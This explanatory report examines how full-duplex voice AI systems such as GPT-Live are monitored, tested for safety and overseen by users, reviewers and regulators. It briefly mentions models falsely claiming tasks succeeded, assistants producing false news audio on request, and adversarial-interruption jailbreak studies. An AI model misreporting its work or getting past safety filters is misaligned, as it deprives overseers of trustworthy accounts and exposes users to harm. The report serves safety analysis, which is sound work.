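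The safety assessments changed in the same way. The draft told providers to evaluate how they handled human takeovers, while the final rules refer more broadly to managing interventions. A provider may still bring in a person, and Article 9 requires content-management staff suited to the service's size and users. But software can respond first, so someone in danger doesn't have to wait for a free supervisor. This also means the provider can comply without any trained person joining the conversation.

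Article 14 of the Chinese rules requires a mode for children in which guardians can receive safety alerts and see a summary of use. The summaries address gradual harms that an alert about a single conversation would miss. Adults get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and software can deliver it without a supervisor.

Penalties depend on the outcome. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, puts the highest fine at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger life or health and cause actual harm. That would pay for very little round-the-clock supervision. Regulators can also shut down a service that refuses to correct serious problems, which gives a large provider a much stronger reason to comply than the fine does.

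## Records and safety tests when speech has no clear turns

A supervisor who misses a dangerous call can still find it later in the record, and a developer can test the model for the same failure before release. Both methods depend on separate messages. A reviewer reads what the user said and how the assistant replied, and a safety test grades the response to a request. Full-duplex speech doesn't come in such pairs, so software has to divide it up first, and a mistake at that stage can change who appears to have said what.

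The monitoring, review and enforcement systems for OpenAI's text models also cover GPT‑Live, according to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the July launch. The voice model works with continuous sound, but Uberti and Malkani explain that the chat window and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still work with user and assistant turns, so OpenAI's servers have to rebuild the turns.

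### From sound to messages

The server does this while the conversation is still going on:

1. As audio arrives, the server produces partial transcripts and collects timing signals.
2. It uses both to infer who has the floor, and builds a queue of messages.
3. The newest message stays provisional. Its wording, its timing and even its speaker can change as more speech arrives.
4. Once one speaker has held the floor long enough for the attribution to be reliable, the server finalises the message.

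Overlapping speech needs extra rules. If the assistant says "okay" while the user is talking, the server shouldn't necessarily turn that into a message, but it often should do so for a substantive interjection. When the user speaks during the assistant's answer, the server prioritizes keeping the displayed answer coherent. This makes the chat easier to read, but it could hide the fact that an answer was interrupted.

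Finalising messages too early breaks up the history and makes its order unstable, while waiting too long delays the transcript and every feature that needs it. OpenAI's solution is to keep a speculative view of the conversation, which can change, for the chat window and an authoritative record of what each side said for the analytics logs. Other systems treat the authoritative record as final, though it can still contain misheard words.

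Uberti and Malkani don't specify which view the live safeguards use, and the difference could matter in an investigation. Suppose a caller and the assistant talk at once, and the server first attributes the caller's "I'll take the whole bottle" to the assistant. A filter checking that provisional message might cut the assistant off for giving dangerous advice. If the server then corrects the attribution, the final record shows the assistant falling silent just as the caller mentioned an overdose. A reviewer can't tell why unless the service also kept the provisional message and the time of the correction.

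### Where an "mm-hmm" goes

GPT‑Live says things like "mhmm" and "yeah" while a person is talking, as HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* describes. Linguists call these backchannels. They usually mean "I'm listening", but can also mean "yes".

A caller might tell an AI pharmacy assistant, "I'm going to take two tablets now", pause briefly, and add, "and another six at bedtime." The assistant might say "mm-hmm" during the pause, then ask whether the caller has eaten today once they have finished speaking. The server could record this exchange in several ways.

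| What the server does with the "mm-hmm" | What the reviewer reads | What the reviewer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Drops it | The caller's whole plan, then a question about food | The assistant failed to object to six tablets |
| Places it after the caller's sentence | The whole plan, then "mm-hmm" and a question about food | The assistant approved six tablets |
| Places it where it occurred | Two tablets, "mm-hmm", six more at bedtime, then a question about food | The assistant was listening, or approved two tablets |

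The words are accurate in all three versions, but the first removes evidence the caller might need. A caller hoping for permission could have taken the sound as a yes, and if they later complained that the assistant had agreed, the record would appear to prove them wrong. The second version makes the assistant look responsible for an overdose it didn't endorse.

Even an exact timestamp on the server may not match what the caller heard. WebRTC, which carries the call, can stretch the sound slightly when data arrives late and then play it faster to catch up. A small shift is enough to move an "mm-hmm" from the pause into the words "another six". A developer can reduce these problems by storing every sound with its start and end times and labelling backchannels separately, but the chat window can still hide them.

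Backchannels from the user also make records harder to interpret, because models react to them differently. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* includes results from a test in which the user says something like "uh-huh" while the model is speaking, and the model should carry on. NVIDIA's model did so 93 percent of the time, as did Google's older Gemini Live 2.0. OpenAI's GPT‑4o Realtime, also an older system, carried on 70 percent of the time and fell silent or said something irrelevant another 25 percent of the time. A reviewer who sees an answer break off after "uh-huh" therefore can't assume that the user objected. If the server dropped the "uh-huh", the reviewer can't see why the answer broke off.

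### Six attempts at the same conversation

OpenAI has published no error rate for its rebuilt turns, but researchers who divide recorded conversations into turns have found the task difficult even without time pressure. *MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for testing full-duplex models over several rounds of conversation. Software first transcribes each speaker's channel and marks the start and end of each fragment of speech. GPT‑4o then reads the fragments in chronological order and decides where each user turn begins and ends.

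GPT‑4o's answers varied between attempts, so the researchers ran it six times on each conversation. They grouped turns from different attempts if the turns overlapped by at least 30 percent, and took the median start and end times of each group. They then merged any resulting turns that still overlapped.

GPT‑4o had the complete conversation each time, including everything after a doubtful boundary. A live server has to mark turns with less of the conversation, but it is built for the task, so its error rate could be higher or lower than GPT‑4o's. An operator could measure this by having two people mark the turns in a sample of recordings and comparing their work with the server's record. Where the two people disagree, the conversation may have no correct division, and a reviewer should treat the recorded turns as one possible reading.

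### Keeping the recording

A reviewer can settle many of these questions by listening to the original audio. It keeps cues that a transcript loses, such as whether the "mm-hmm" sounded like approval, especially if the service stores the user and the assistant on separate channels. A reviewer of a video session also needs the video. If an assistant suddenly says "Stop, the pan is smoking", the transcript can't show whether there was any smoke.

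Keeping this material risks privacy much more than keeping text does. A voice can identify a speaker who never gives a name, and may reveal an illness or an approximate age. The recording also includes any bystanders, and a camera adds their faces and the inside of people's homes. A service can delete a name from a transcript fairly easily, but disguising a voice enough to hide who is speaking may also remove the signs of age and distress that made the audio worth keeping.

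As a compromise, a service could keep the recording for a short time and then delete everything except passages that a filter or the user has flagged. Reviewers would then lose any case that nobody flagged in time. With a 48-hour limit, for example, the recording of a fraudulent call would be gone before a victim who checks their bank account once a week discovered the loss. For proactive video assistants, a service could keep only the few seconds of video before each unprompted remark. Reviewers could then see what led to the warning about the pan, but they would have no video if the pan burned while the assistant stayed silent.

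OpenAI's tests use real recordings, but only from users who chose to share their voice conversations to improve the models. Before using a recording, OpenAI checks that the permission is still in effect and takes steps to reduce the personal information in it. Requiring permission protects users but probably also affects which conversations appear in the tests. People who have just talked about suicide or an affair may be less willing to share the recording than people who asked about train times.

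Before the launch, OpenAI also sent the audio from a small but growing share of live Advanced Voice sessions to GPT‑Live. GPT‑Live processed it in the background, and users heard only Advanced Voice. Uberti and Malkani don't mention OpenAI asking these users for permission or keeping the audio. The trial revealed faults that appeared only in long sessions or after a lost connection. It couldn't show how people respond to GPT‑Live, because the users were reacting to Advanced Voice's replies.

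### OpenAI's tests of GPT‑Live

In its safety tests, OpenAI compared GPT‑Live‑1 and the smaller GPT‑Live‑1 mini with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode, using two sets of spoken prompts. The first set came from the shared recordings. For the second, OpenAI used its safety policies to generate text prompts aimed at difficult and rare cases, then converted them into speech.

The scores below run from 0 to 1 and presumably give the share of responses that met OpenAI's safety standard. In each cell, the older model's score comes first and GPT‑Live's second.

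| Category | Real prompts, full model | Real prompts, mini | Synthetic prompts, full model | Synthetic prompts, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
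| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Hate | Not tested | Not tested | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |
| Gore | Not tested | Not tested | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |

Most scores rose, some a great deal. But OpenAI built the real-prompt set around cases that the older models weren't yet handling ideally. This favours the newer model, because even a model that was only equally good overall would probably do better than the older ones on those cases. OpenAI notes that it made both sets deliberately hard, so neither shows how often failures happen in ordinary use.

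Two scores fell, both on real prompts. The full model dropped from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance, and the mini model from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content. OpenAI calls both declines slight and says neither is statistically significant. But if the first decline is real, failures rose by half, from 12 to 18 per hundred prompts.

The system card gives no sample sizes, so it's hard to tell how reassuring the lack of significance is. If each model had answered a separate set of prompts, a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would become significant at the usual 5 percent level with about 270 prompts per model. With only 100 per model, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.04, so the test couldn't rule out a serious decline.

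On synthetic prompts, the full model's emotional reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI explains that the synthetic cases are clear and deliberately constructed, while the real ones often include ambiguity, a longer history and persistent attempts to steer the model. People come to rely on an assistant gradually, so the real prompts, on which GPT‑Live did worse, are probably the better guide for this category.

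It is also unclear from the testing procedure how much the sound of the prompts affected the results. For real prompts, OpenAI says it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates it. It doesn't specify whether the model received the recording or the transcript. If the model received the transcript, the test couldn't show how it reacts to a frightened voice. The synthetic prompts reached the model as audio, but synthetic speech may not sound much like someone in distress. OpenAI also ran the tests with delegation switched on, to match real use, so some safe answers may be due to the background model.

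In red teaming, people inside and outside OpenAI tried to provoke unsafe behaviour, including behaviour that depends on the voice itself. They tested for childlike voices, impersonation, scams and attempts to identify a speaker, among other things. OpenAI reports that the system's handling of voice cloning and impersonation followed company policies by default, and that later rounds of testing confirmed the fixes for other problems. It gives no figures for these results.

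### The October update

GPT‑Live‑1.1 replaced the first version in October 2026, alongside a smaller model, Quip. OpenAI's index of safety reports, *Deployment safety*, lists a system card for GPT‑Live‑1.1. According to a Russian-language press summary, kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1*, the new models generally match their predecessors on safety but did worse on sexual content, mental health, emotional reliance, and cruelty or gore. OpenAI intends to investigate the causes and improve the results in later releases.

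The summary includes no scores and doesn't report the two models separately in these areas, so the declines could be tiny or substantial. The decline in the emotional reliance category deserves the most attention because GPT‑Live‑1 had already scored lower than Advanced Voice on real prompts there. If the two tests were similar, a second decline makes it less likely that the first was due to chance.

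OpenAI also tested whether the models admit their own failures. On programming tasks, the full model admitted a problem more often than its predecessor, while Quip did slightly worse. When the testers removed internet access, the pattern reversed. Such admissions matter to reviewers because a spoken claim that a task succeeded may be the only account of the task in the conversation record. According to kv.by, the tests ran without the safeguards used in the public versions.

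Measurements from live use could show whether such declines affect many people. OpenAI explains in its report on the text model GPT‑5.1 that these measurements can show how common a problem is and how users' behaviour changes. Its tests before release instead focus on near-worst cases, typically very long conversations in which earlier turns contain bad behaviour from past models. OpenAI says it can measure prevalence for GPT‑Live too, but its July system card reports no rates.

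### Ten harmful requests in a row

Public benchmarks let researchers compare models from different developers. Several use AdvBench, a list of 520 plainly harmful requests. Another benchmark, VoiceBench, provides these requests as speech. Zhang and colleagues arranged the recordings into 100 conversations, each with ten randomly chosen requests. The user lets the model finish each answer in one version and interrupts in every round in the other. GPT‑4o judged whether each response avoided harmful content.

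They tested two full-duplex models, Moshi and Freeze-Omni, along with a half-duplex model and a cascaded system for comparison.

| System | First request, no interruptions | Average over ten, no interruptions | First request, interruptions | Average over ten, interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (full-duplex) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Freeze-Omni (full-duplex) | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
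| VocalNet (half-duplex) | 94.8% | 99.1% | 94.8% | 99.4% |
| Cascaded system using GPT‑4o | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% |

Interruptions and additional rounds made little difference to refusals. Moshi averaged 89.8 percent over the first five uninterrupted rounds, and its ten-round average implies about 92 percent over the last five, so the ten-round average does not hide a drop in the second half.

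Moshi's refusal rate of 91 percent offers less protection over a whole conversation. If each response were independent of the others, a user who made ten harmful requests would have a 61 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. With Freeze-Omni's refusal rate of 99.7 percent, the chance would be 3 percent.

Moshi's score may also be partly due to weakness in other areas. Its success rate on ordinary questions fell from 68 percent in the first round to an average of 41.9 percent over ten rounds. A model that answers a harmful request with nonsense produces no harmful content, and GPT‑4o may have counted such answers as refusals. Such a model could become more dangerous as its developers make it more capable.

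The requests in each conversation are also unrelated to one another, so the test doesn't include a user who gradually leads a model towards something it should refuse. Nine obviously harmful requests might even make a model more likely to refuse the tenth. That would fit the rise in VocalNet's refusals after the first round, though Zhang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

NVIDIA's full-duplex model scored a perfect 100 on the same 520 requests, presented one at a time. With no failures in 520 independent trials, the true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. NVIDIA also warns that the model may be less safe than the text model inside it, because training for speech, timing and tool use involves compromises.

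NVIDIA's comparison table gives Moshi a score of 44.2 on these requests, while Zhang and colleagues report about 90 percent. Neither paper explains the gap. The two teams may have counted muddled replies differently or run the model with different settings. Until someone finds the cause, a refusal rate from one paper can't serve as a baseline for a model in another.

The finding that interruptions make little difference may not hold more widely either. *Duplex Jail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) studied adversarial interruptions and found that timing changed the results and the effects varied across models.

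### Risks without a score

None of these results covers live video, because GPT‑Live doesn't yet accept it and the two refusal benchmarks use only speech. A developer who adds a camera to a voice assistant can't rely on its earlier scores, because a spoken question about pills that seems harmless on its own can be dangerous to answer when the video shows a child holding them.

The tests also don't measure the exposure window. A grader who only marks responses as safe or unsafe counts six seconds of dangerous instructions and a single dangerous word as equal failures. A test of the complete product would have to run with the product's safeguards on. It would also have to count the harmless answers those safeguards stop, because a model that refuses everything scores 100 percent on AdvBench.

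Zhang and colleagues also didn't test how models handle backchannels, such as an "uh-huh" from the user. Refusal scores don't measure whether an assistant murmurs "yeah" while someone describes a plan to hurt themselves. If the transcription software drops short acknowledgements, the grader can't catch that "yeah".

In long sessions, a model may also lose information from earlier in the conversation. NVIDIA trained its model on at most about two minutes of audio context and warns that the model may not reliably retain anything older. OpenAI's servers compress the earlier part of a long conversation. If a user mentions a penicillin allergy in the first minute and asks about leftover antibiotics in the fortieth, a safe answer depends on whether the compressed version still includes the allergy. A tester could mention such a fact at the start of a call and ask about it before and after the compression.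 Ten short requests in a row can't reveal this failure, and a reviewer who has the full transcript may not realise that the model no longer had all of it.

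## Whether users can oversee a system by interrupting it

A supervisor can listen to only a small share of calls, and a reviewer usually reads a conversation after it has ended. The user hears the whole conversation as it happens. In a full-duplex system, the user can also object at any moment, so the speed that makes filtering harder might give the user more control.

### The argument from interactivity

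Thinking Machines makes the strongest case for this view. The company is mainly concerned with the quality of the work, but its argument extends naturally to oversight:

1. People can't specify everything they want in advance.
2. Systems that work in turns, or alone for long periods, leave people little room to correct the work.
3. Continuous exchange restores that room.
4. So continuous exchange keeps people in control.

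According to Thinking Machines, people are losing their place in AI work because "the interface has no room for them", even though the work still needs them. It quotes another developer's report that some users found a recent model too slow to work with interactively, and that the model programmed better when left to run alone. Thinking Machines compares working in turns to settling a serious disagreement by email.

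An example in *IHBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, shows the appeal of overseeing a system by interrupting it. An agent is explaining which documents an insurance claim requires when the caller cuts in to say, "Actually, it was my work address, not home." The caller hadn't planned to say this and might have forgotten it by the end of a long explanation.

### What people leave out of their instructions

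The claim that people can't specify everything in advance is plausible for long tasks. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write two specifications for a project, one for an AI system and one for a human colleague. It proposes that AI tools for long tasks include rough drafts, test runs and check-ins. But the participants never ran their specifications, so the study can't show whether such features improve the result.

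Some requests, such as asking for the last train to Leeds on a Sunday, need no correction because they already include nearly everything that matters. Thinking Machines could fairly reply that these requests don't need much oversight. Rough drafts are a harder problem for its argument because each one is a finished unit. To inspect a draft, a user needs the system to stop and show it, and a response time of 0.4 seconds doesn't help much with that.

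### Correcting work already under way

People can already interrupt many systems that aren't full-duplex. A user can talk over ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and some text agents accept new instructions while they work. The blogger lilyzhng, in *Thoughts on Thinking Machine's Interaction Model*, reports that the programming tool Open Code changes course when the user redirects it mid-task, while Claude Code ignores the new direction. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that better software around an ordinary model can give users more opportunity to intervene.

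Voice gains more from the full-duplex design. A turn-based system may treat a cough or an "mm" as an interruption, so users learn to keep quiet while it talks. FD-bench v1.5 plays recorded audio to a model and checks how it handles interruptions, backchannels, background speech and remarks meant for someone else. In Thinking Machines' own results, its model had an average score of 77.8, far above the 39.0 to 54.3 of six configurations of competing models.

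People may also convey more by speaking than by typing. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. Students who spoke used more words, repeated themselves more and covered a wider range of ideas, while those who typed were more concise and refined their points. This supports the claim that people can give a model more of what they know through speech. But the study shows only an association, and a correction often needs the precision that typing encourages.

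Thinking Machines also cites a 1991 chapter by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who identified features of a medium that help people understand one another. The company lists three of them, which are sharing the same surroundings, receiving words as the other person produces them, and being able to send and receive at once. Clark and Brennan also include being able to review a message and to revise it before sending, which text allows and live speech doesn't. Continuous exchange is faster, but overseers lose the ability to review what was said, which they often need.

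### Whether the correction reaches the work

Suppose a caller interrupts an AI insurance agent to say that a claim should list their work address instead of their home address. According to *IHBench*, the agent must stop talking, recognise the remark as a correction, update the claim, avoid repeating what the caller has already heard, and resume at the right step. Most tests of interruption cover only how the agent stops and reacts, so they could miss an agent that falls silent within 200 milliseconds, says "Got it", and still files the claim with the home address.

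Corrections can also get lost because the system ignores how a person speaks. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* describes a June 2026 study in which Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou tested four live voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The systems approved wire transfers that callers authorised in frightened voices. They also enrolled callers whose agreement was plainly sarcastic, which most people would have understood as an objection. The study didn't include GPT‑Live, and newer systems may do better.

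A correction can also fail at the background model. Suppose the live model has handed over the claim, and the background model has entered the home address before the caller interrupts. Thinking Machines' two models share their context, so the correction should be available to both, but the caller can't hear whether the background model has used it. Goedecke, in *Thinking Machines and interaction models*, doubts that the live model will always know which tasks to hand over, and wonders whether it will keep taking back what it has just said as better answers arrive.

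Users could see whether a correction had taken effect if the application displayed the current details of the task, such as "Address: home", and changed them only when the background model confirmed the update. Long tasks on the web need this too. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests whether web agents can adapt when a user changes the instructions once or several times during a task. The tasks involve lasting changes to websites, so an agent that accepts a correction may also have to undo earlier actions.

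### Noticing that something is wrong

An interruption helps only if the user realises that there is something to correct. The chance that a user corrects a given mistake is

*n* × *t* × *k*

where *n* is the chance that the user notices it, *t* the chance that a user who notices speaks up in time, and *k* the chance that the system then applies the correction properly.

Suppose that with a slow system *n* is 40 percent, *t* is 60 percent and *k* is 90 percent. The user then corrects about 22 percent of mistakes. If a full-duplex system raises *t* to 90 percent and changes nothing else, the user corrects about 32 percent. But if its fluent speech also makes users notice fewer mistakes, lowering *n* to 25 percent, they correct only about 20 percent and have less control than with the slow system. With these assumed numbers, the faster system is better only if users still notice at least 27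 percent of mistakes.

There are reasons to expect *n* to fall. A listener who stops to think for ten seconds misses about 25 words, whereas a reader can stop to check a figure without missing anything. *Why we believe chatbots* (2026) argues that people take fluency and responsiveness as signs of competence and so examine an answer less critically. WordDisk's *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation* adds that people can reread written text, which makes it easier to notice contradictions.

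However, a user of a full-duplex system can ask it to wait. OpenAI says people can tell ChatGPT to slow down, or to stay quiet while they think. This helps only if the user already has a doubt, because otherwise they have no reason to ask for a pause.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly compare how many errors people catch in an AI system's spoken answers and in the same answers in writing. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* comes close. Participants submitted 20 prepared questions on subjects such as medication and travel, and either read the answers or both read and heard them. They then rated each answer's accuracy and risk, and how likely they were to check it elsewhere. Participants couldn't interrupt, and because everyone had the written text, the study couldn't measure what people miss when they only listen.

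In an older study that offers more direct evidence, Anderl and colleagues (2024) gave people accurate and partly inaccurate information from a text chatbot, a voice agent or a static encyclopedia page. According to the summary in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), conversational presentation made information seem more credible and inaccuracies harder to detect. Both the text chatbot and the voice agent had this effect, so the conversational form may matter more than the sound.

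Research on human speakers also gives some reason to doubt that speech itself is the problem. In *I Told You So!*, about 250 participants used audio, a transcript or video to judge whether people were lying. The medium made no significant difference to their accuracy. But this may not apply to voice models, because a liar knows the truth and may reveal it by accident, while a voice model can state a wrong dose in the same tone as a right one.

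Helping users notice errors may therefore do more good than making the system respond faster. In experiments with written answers, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from an AI system. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent. A voice assistant can show its sources on a screen, along with any number, name or date that would cause serious problems if misheard.

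Sources alone won't solve the problem, because people can't check everything. *The Decision to Verify* cites a finding that 88 percent of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. A user who interrupted to check each claim would rarely get a full answer.

Some users can't check the screen. *Say It My Way* describes how blind people used a conversational assistant that answers questions about images, across 418 interactions. Participants generally trusted the text it read to them if it fitted what they expected, so a plausible-sounding error gave them no cue to interrupt. For medication labels and medical reports, they therefore preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools before acting.

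### When the user has come to depend on the system

Interrupting a system works as oversight only if the user wants to catch its mistakes. Someone who is becoming emotionally dependent on the system may not object to any single reply. They can end the session at any time, but part of the harm is that they no longer want to.

A randomised trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined, among other questions, whether voice makes dependence more likely. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, during which they exchanged more than 300,000 messages. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine conditions. OpenAI says the researchers pre-registered the trial, meaning they recorded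 their plan in advance.

The trial measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use. The researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of them. Fang and colleagues had reported differences between voice and text in a March 2025 version of the paper, but those differences do not appear in the revised version.

This makes a large effect of voice over four weeks unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each of the three modes had about 327 people. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, and would often miss smaller differences. The trial also took place more than a year before GPT‑Live, so it tested an older kind of voice.

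In every condition, people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so heavier use may have caused the harm, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. 404 Media reports that a later study, which followed more than 2,000 people for a year, also found that those who used chatbots more were lonelier. Again, the chatbot use may have caused the loneliness, or lonelier people may have used chatbots more.

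Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more socially drawn to it, tended to depend on it more. Those people are probably also the least inclined to interrupt it, so a service can't rely on them to report problems. GPT‑Live's lower score on real prompts involving emotional reliance adds to the concern, although OpenAI didn't find the drop statistically significant.

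### When the user wants the harmful output

Someone misusing a voice model may oversee it carefully, listening to its output, interrupting when it is unconvincing, and telling it to sound more urgent. Low latency gives them more control too, which lets them do more harm.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked voice assistants to produce audio that repeated false claims. ChatGPT Voice made a realistic radio segment about a supposedly leaked document that showed France preparing for war by promoting more than 200 military officers. It refused to repeat any of the five false health claims, while Google's Gemini Live repeated one. Both assistants were more willing to help with political falsehoods. When an assistant complied, the user got what they had asked for, and the people who needed protection weren't in the conversation.

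Protection against misuse therefore has to come from the model's refusals and from filters that the user can't switch off. Thinking Machines trained its model to refuse in natural spoken language and to keep refusing over long conversations. It reports that the model refused 99.0 percent of the harmful prompts in the HarmBench test set, but it ran that test in text. The score doesn't measure how the model responds to a user who keeps talking over its refusals.

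### When the person called doesn't know it is an AI

A person who answers a call from an AI system can interrupt it as easily as any other user can, but if they believe the caller is human, they won't think to ask for a human and may blame a strange answer on a bad connection.

On 1 October 2026, Tavus, a company that sells AI video characters, announced Griffin, a model that sees, hears, speaks and moves at the same time. Tavus says that 48 percent of people who had a one-minute video call with Griffin, without being told what it was, believed they had talked to a real person. The company calls Griffin the first model to pass the Turing test face to face.

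Tavus reported this figure for its own product, and its summary doesn't include the number of participants. With 50 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 34 to 62 percent, and with 1,000, from 45 to 51 percent. The summary also leaves out how often people recognized a real caller as a person. If they did so 95 percent of the time, Griffin would still be easy to tell apart from people on average, but if poor video and suspicion lowered that rate to 55 percent, Griffin would be nearly as convincing as a person.

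The best-known text experiment avoided this problem by letting judges compare an AI system with a real person. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that judges picked GPT‑4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when its instructions gave it a persona. A score of 50 percent in that test means that judges can't tell the difference, but it has no special meaning in a test like Tavus's. Even so, if Griffin's 48 percent held up in ordinary use, nearly half the people it called wouldn't know they were dealing with a machine.

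The law in some places requires callers to tell them:

| Place | What the rules require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction starts | Doesn't apply where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
| United States, federal | Calls with an AI-generated voice generally need prior consent, and must identify the business responsible | Identifying the business doesn't reveal that the voice is an AI |
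| California | Automated calls that play a recorded message must first announce whether the message uses an AI-generated voice | Written for recordings, so its application to a live conversation is less clear |
| Utah | Businesses using generative AI in consumer transactions must disclose it when a person clearly asks | In most transactions, the person has to suspect it first |

The European duty is in Article 50 of the AI Act and has applied since 2 August 2026. The exception for obvious cases would be hard to claim for a system that fools nearly half its callers. The American consent rule is based on a 2024 Federal Communications Commission decision that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under an older law on automated calls. The commission proposed a specific duty to disclose AI voices later that year, but had not adopted it by late 2025.

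A fraudster will ignore these rules. OpenAI has added an inaudible watermark, SynthID, to supported GPT‑Live audio and offers a public tool that can detect it. A victim with a recording could use the tool to show where the voice came from, but probably only after the call.

For callers who follow the law, a recorded disclosure is safer than one the model speaks, and software can repeat it if the call passes to someone else. When the person asks "Are you real?", the software can give a fixed answer instead of letting the model improvise one. The person then knows they are talking to an AI and can ask for a human or hang up, but they still have to notice if the assistant gets their address wrong.

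## Stopping speech and holding back actions

A system can hold an action for a second or a day, but once someone hears it speak, it can only cut the sentence short, correct it or follow it up. Suppose an insurance assistant has a caller's address wrong. If it reads the address aloud, it can only correct itself afterward. If it is about to file a claim with that address, the insurer's software can hold the claim until the caller has approved the details, so the mistake never takes effect.

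### From steering to hanging up

OpenAI has five measures for potentially unsafe moments in a GPT‑Live conversation. Roughly from least to most severe, the system can steer the response, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show written support resources, or end the voice conversation. OpenAI does not report how often it uses any of them wrongly, but mistakes with some measures are likely to be much more serious than mistakes with others.

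Steering changes what the model says next without stopping the conversation. Developers who build on GPT‑Live can steer it by sending an instruction of up to 500 tokens, for example to refuse the last request briefly and then wait. If a filter triggers this by mistake, the user gets a vaguer answer than they should have. This does little harm each time, but the user may never learn that a filter stepped in. A nurse who asks about a maximum dose may conclude that the assistant doesn't know, and so not report the error. Steering can also fail because the model may not follow the instruction. The developer's software gets a receipt, but this means only that the instruction should have reached the model by then. OpenAI also warns developers not to copy a user's words into the instruction, because that would let the user write part of it.

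Interrupting stops a sentence partway, which can leave the listener with half a warning, as in the bleach example. LiveKit, whose software connects voice models to applications, explains in its GPT‑Live documentation that applications have no command to cancel a response, because the model starts and ends its own turns. An instruction can prompt the model to stop talking, but to be sure that no more audio reaches the caller, OpenAI advises developers to mute or drop the output, discard any audio queued in the player, send the correction, and resume only after clearing the old audio. A similar-looking command mutes the caller's microphone and leaves the assistant talking.

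A spoken safety message is harder to miss than a written one, so an unneeded one is more annoying. Someone asking about a suicide in a novel may have to listen to advice about helplines. Other people in the room can hear the message too. If a user quietly asks how to leave a violent partner and the phone announces a domestic abuse helpline, the message could put them in danger.

Written resources avoid that problem, and the user can return to them after the call. They also interrupt less than a spoken message, so a service can show them earlier, when its filter is less certain. But a driver or a blind user may not see them, and an ordinary phone call has no screen to show them on.

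Ending the call is the only measure that cuts the user off completely, which is largely the purpose when the user is misusing the system. OpenAI says its automated monitors for biological and chemical risks may end a call when they detect a potentially harmful conversation, or make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it. If a monitor cuts off a biology student by mistake, the student loses a few minutes and thinks a little less of the service.

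### Ending a call with someone in crisis

When a user is suicidal, even a correct alarm can lead to harm if the system responds by hanging up. This leaves the user alone just after they have admitted how bad things are, and they may take it as a rejection. OpenAI reserves ending the conversation for "higher-risk cases" but doesn't specify whether these include a person in crisis.

The software can mute the model without hanging up. It can then play a message that clinicians have approved and keep the connection open while it looks for a trained person. Muting addresses one argument for hanging up, which is that the model may be making the crisis worse, perhaps by agreeing that the user's family would be better off without them, and that each further sentence could add to the harm.

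Developers can build this separation into their applications. OpenAI notes that a spoken goodbye doesn't disconnect a GPT‑Live call, so the application has to supply a separate function to do that. After a self-harm alert, a service could disable that function until a person has joined, while leaving the user free to hang up. If nobody is available, a recorded voice repeating a helpline number is probably better than a dead line, though it is a poor substitute for conversation.

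### Why an action can wait

The split between GPT‑Live and its background model leaves time for checks because a slow tool call delays only its own result, as Uberti and Malkani explain. A two-second check before every sentence would ruin a conversation, but before a money transfer it delays the confirmation by two seconds, and the caller can ask about something else in the meantime. In the exposure formula, the buffer for an action can be as long as the check requires.

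Uniphore's *Multi-Layer Guardrails for Voice Agents* describes how one supplier of business voice agents uses this time. While the language model is still reasoning about a request, small classifiers check the same request in 40 to 50 milliseconds. A large classifier would take about 600. The language model may get as far as drafting a tool call, but the software doesn't carry it out until the checks have passed. The call then goes through checks of its own:

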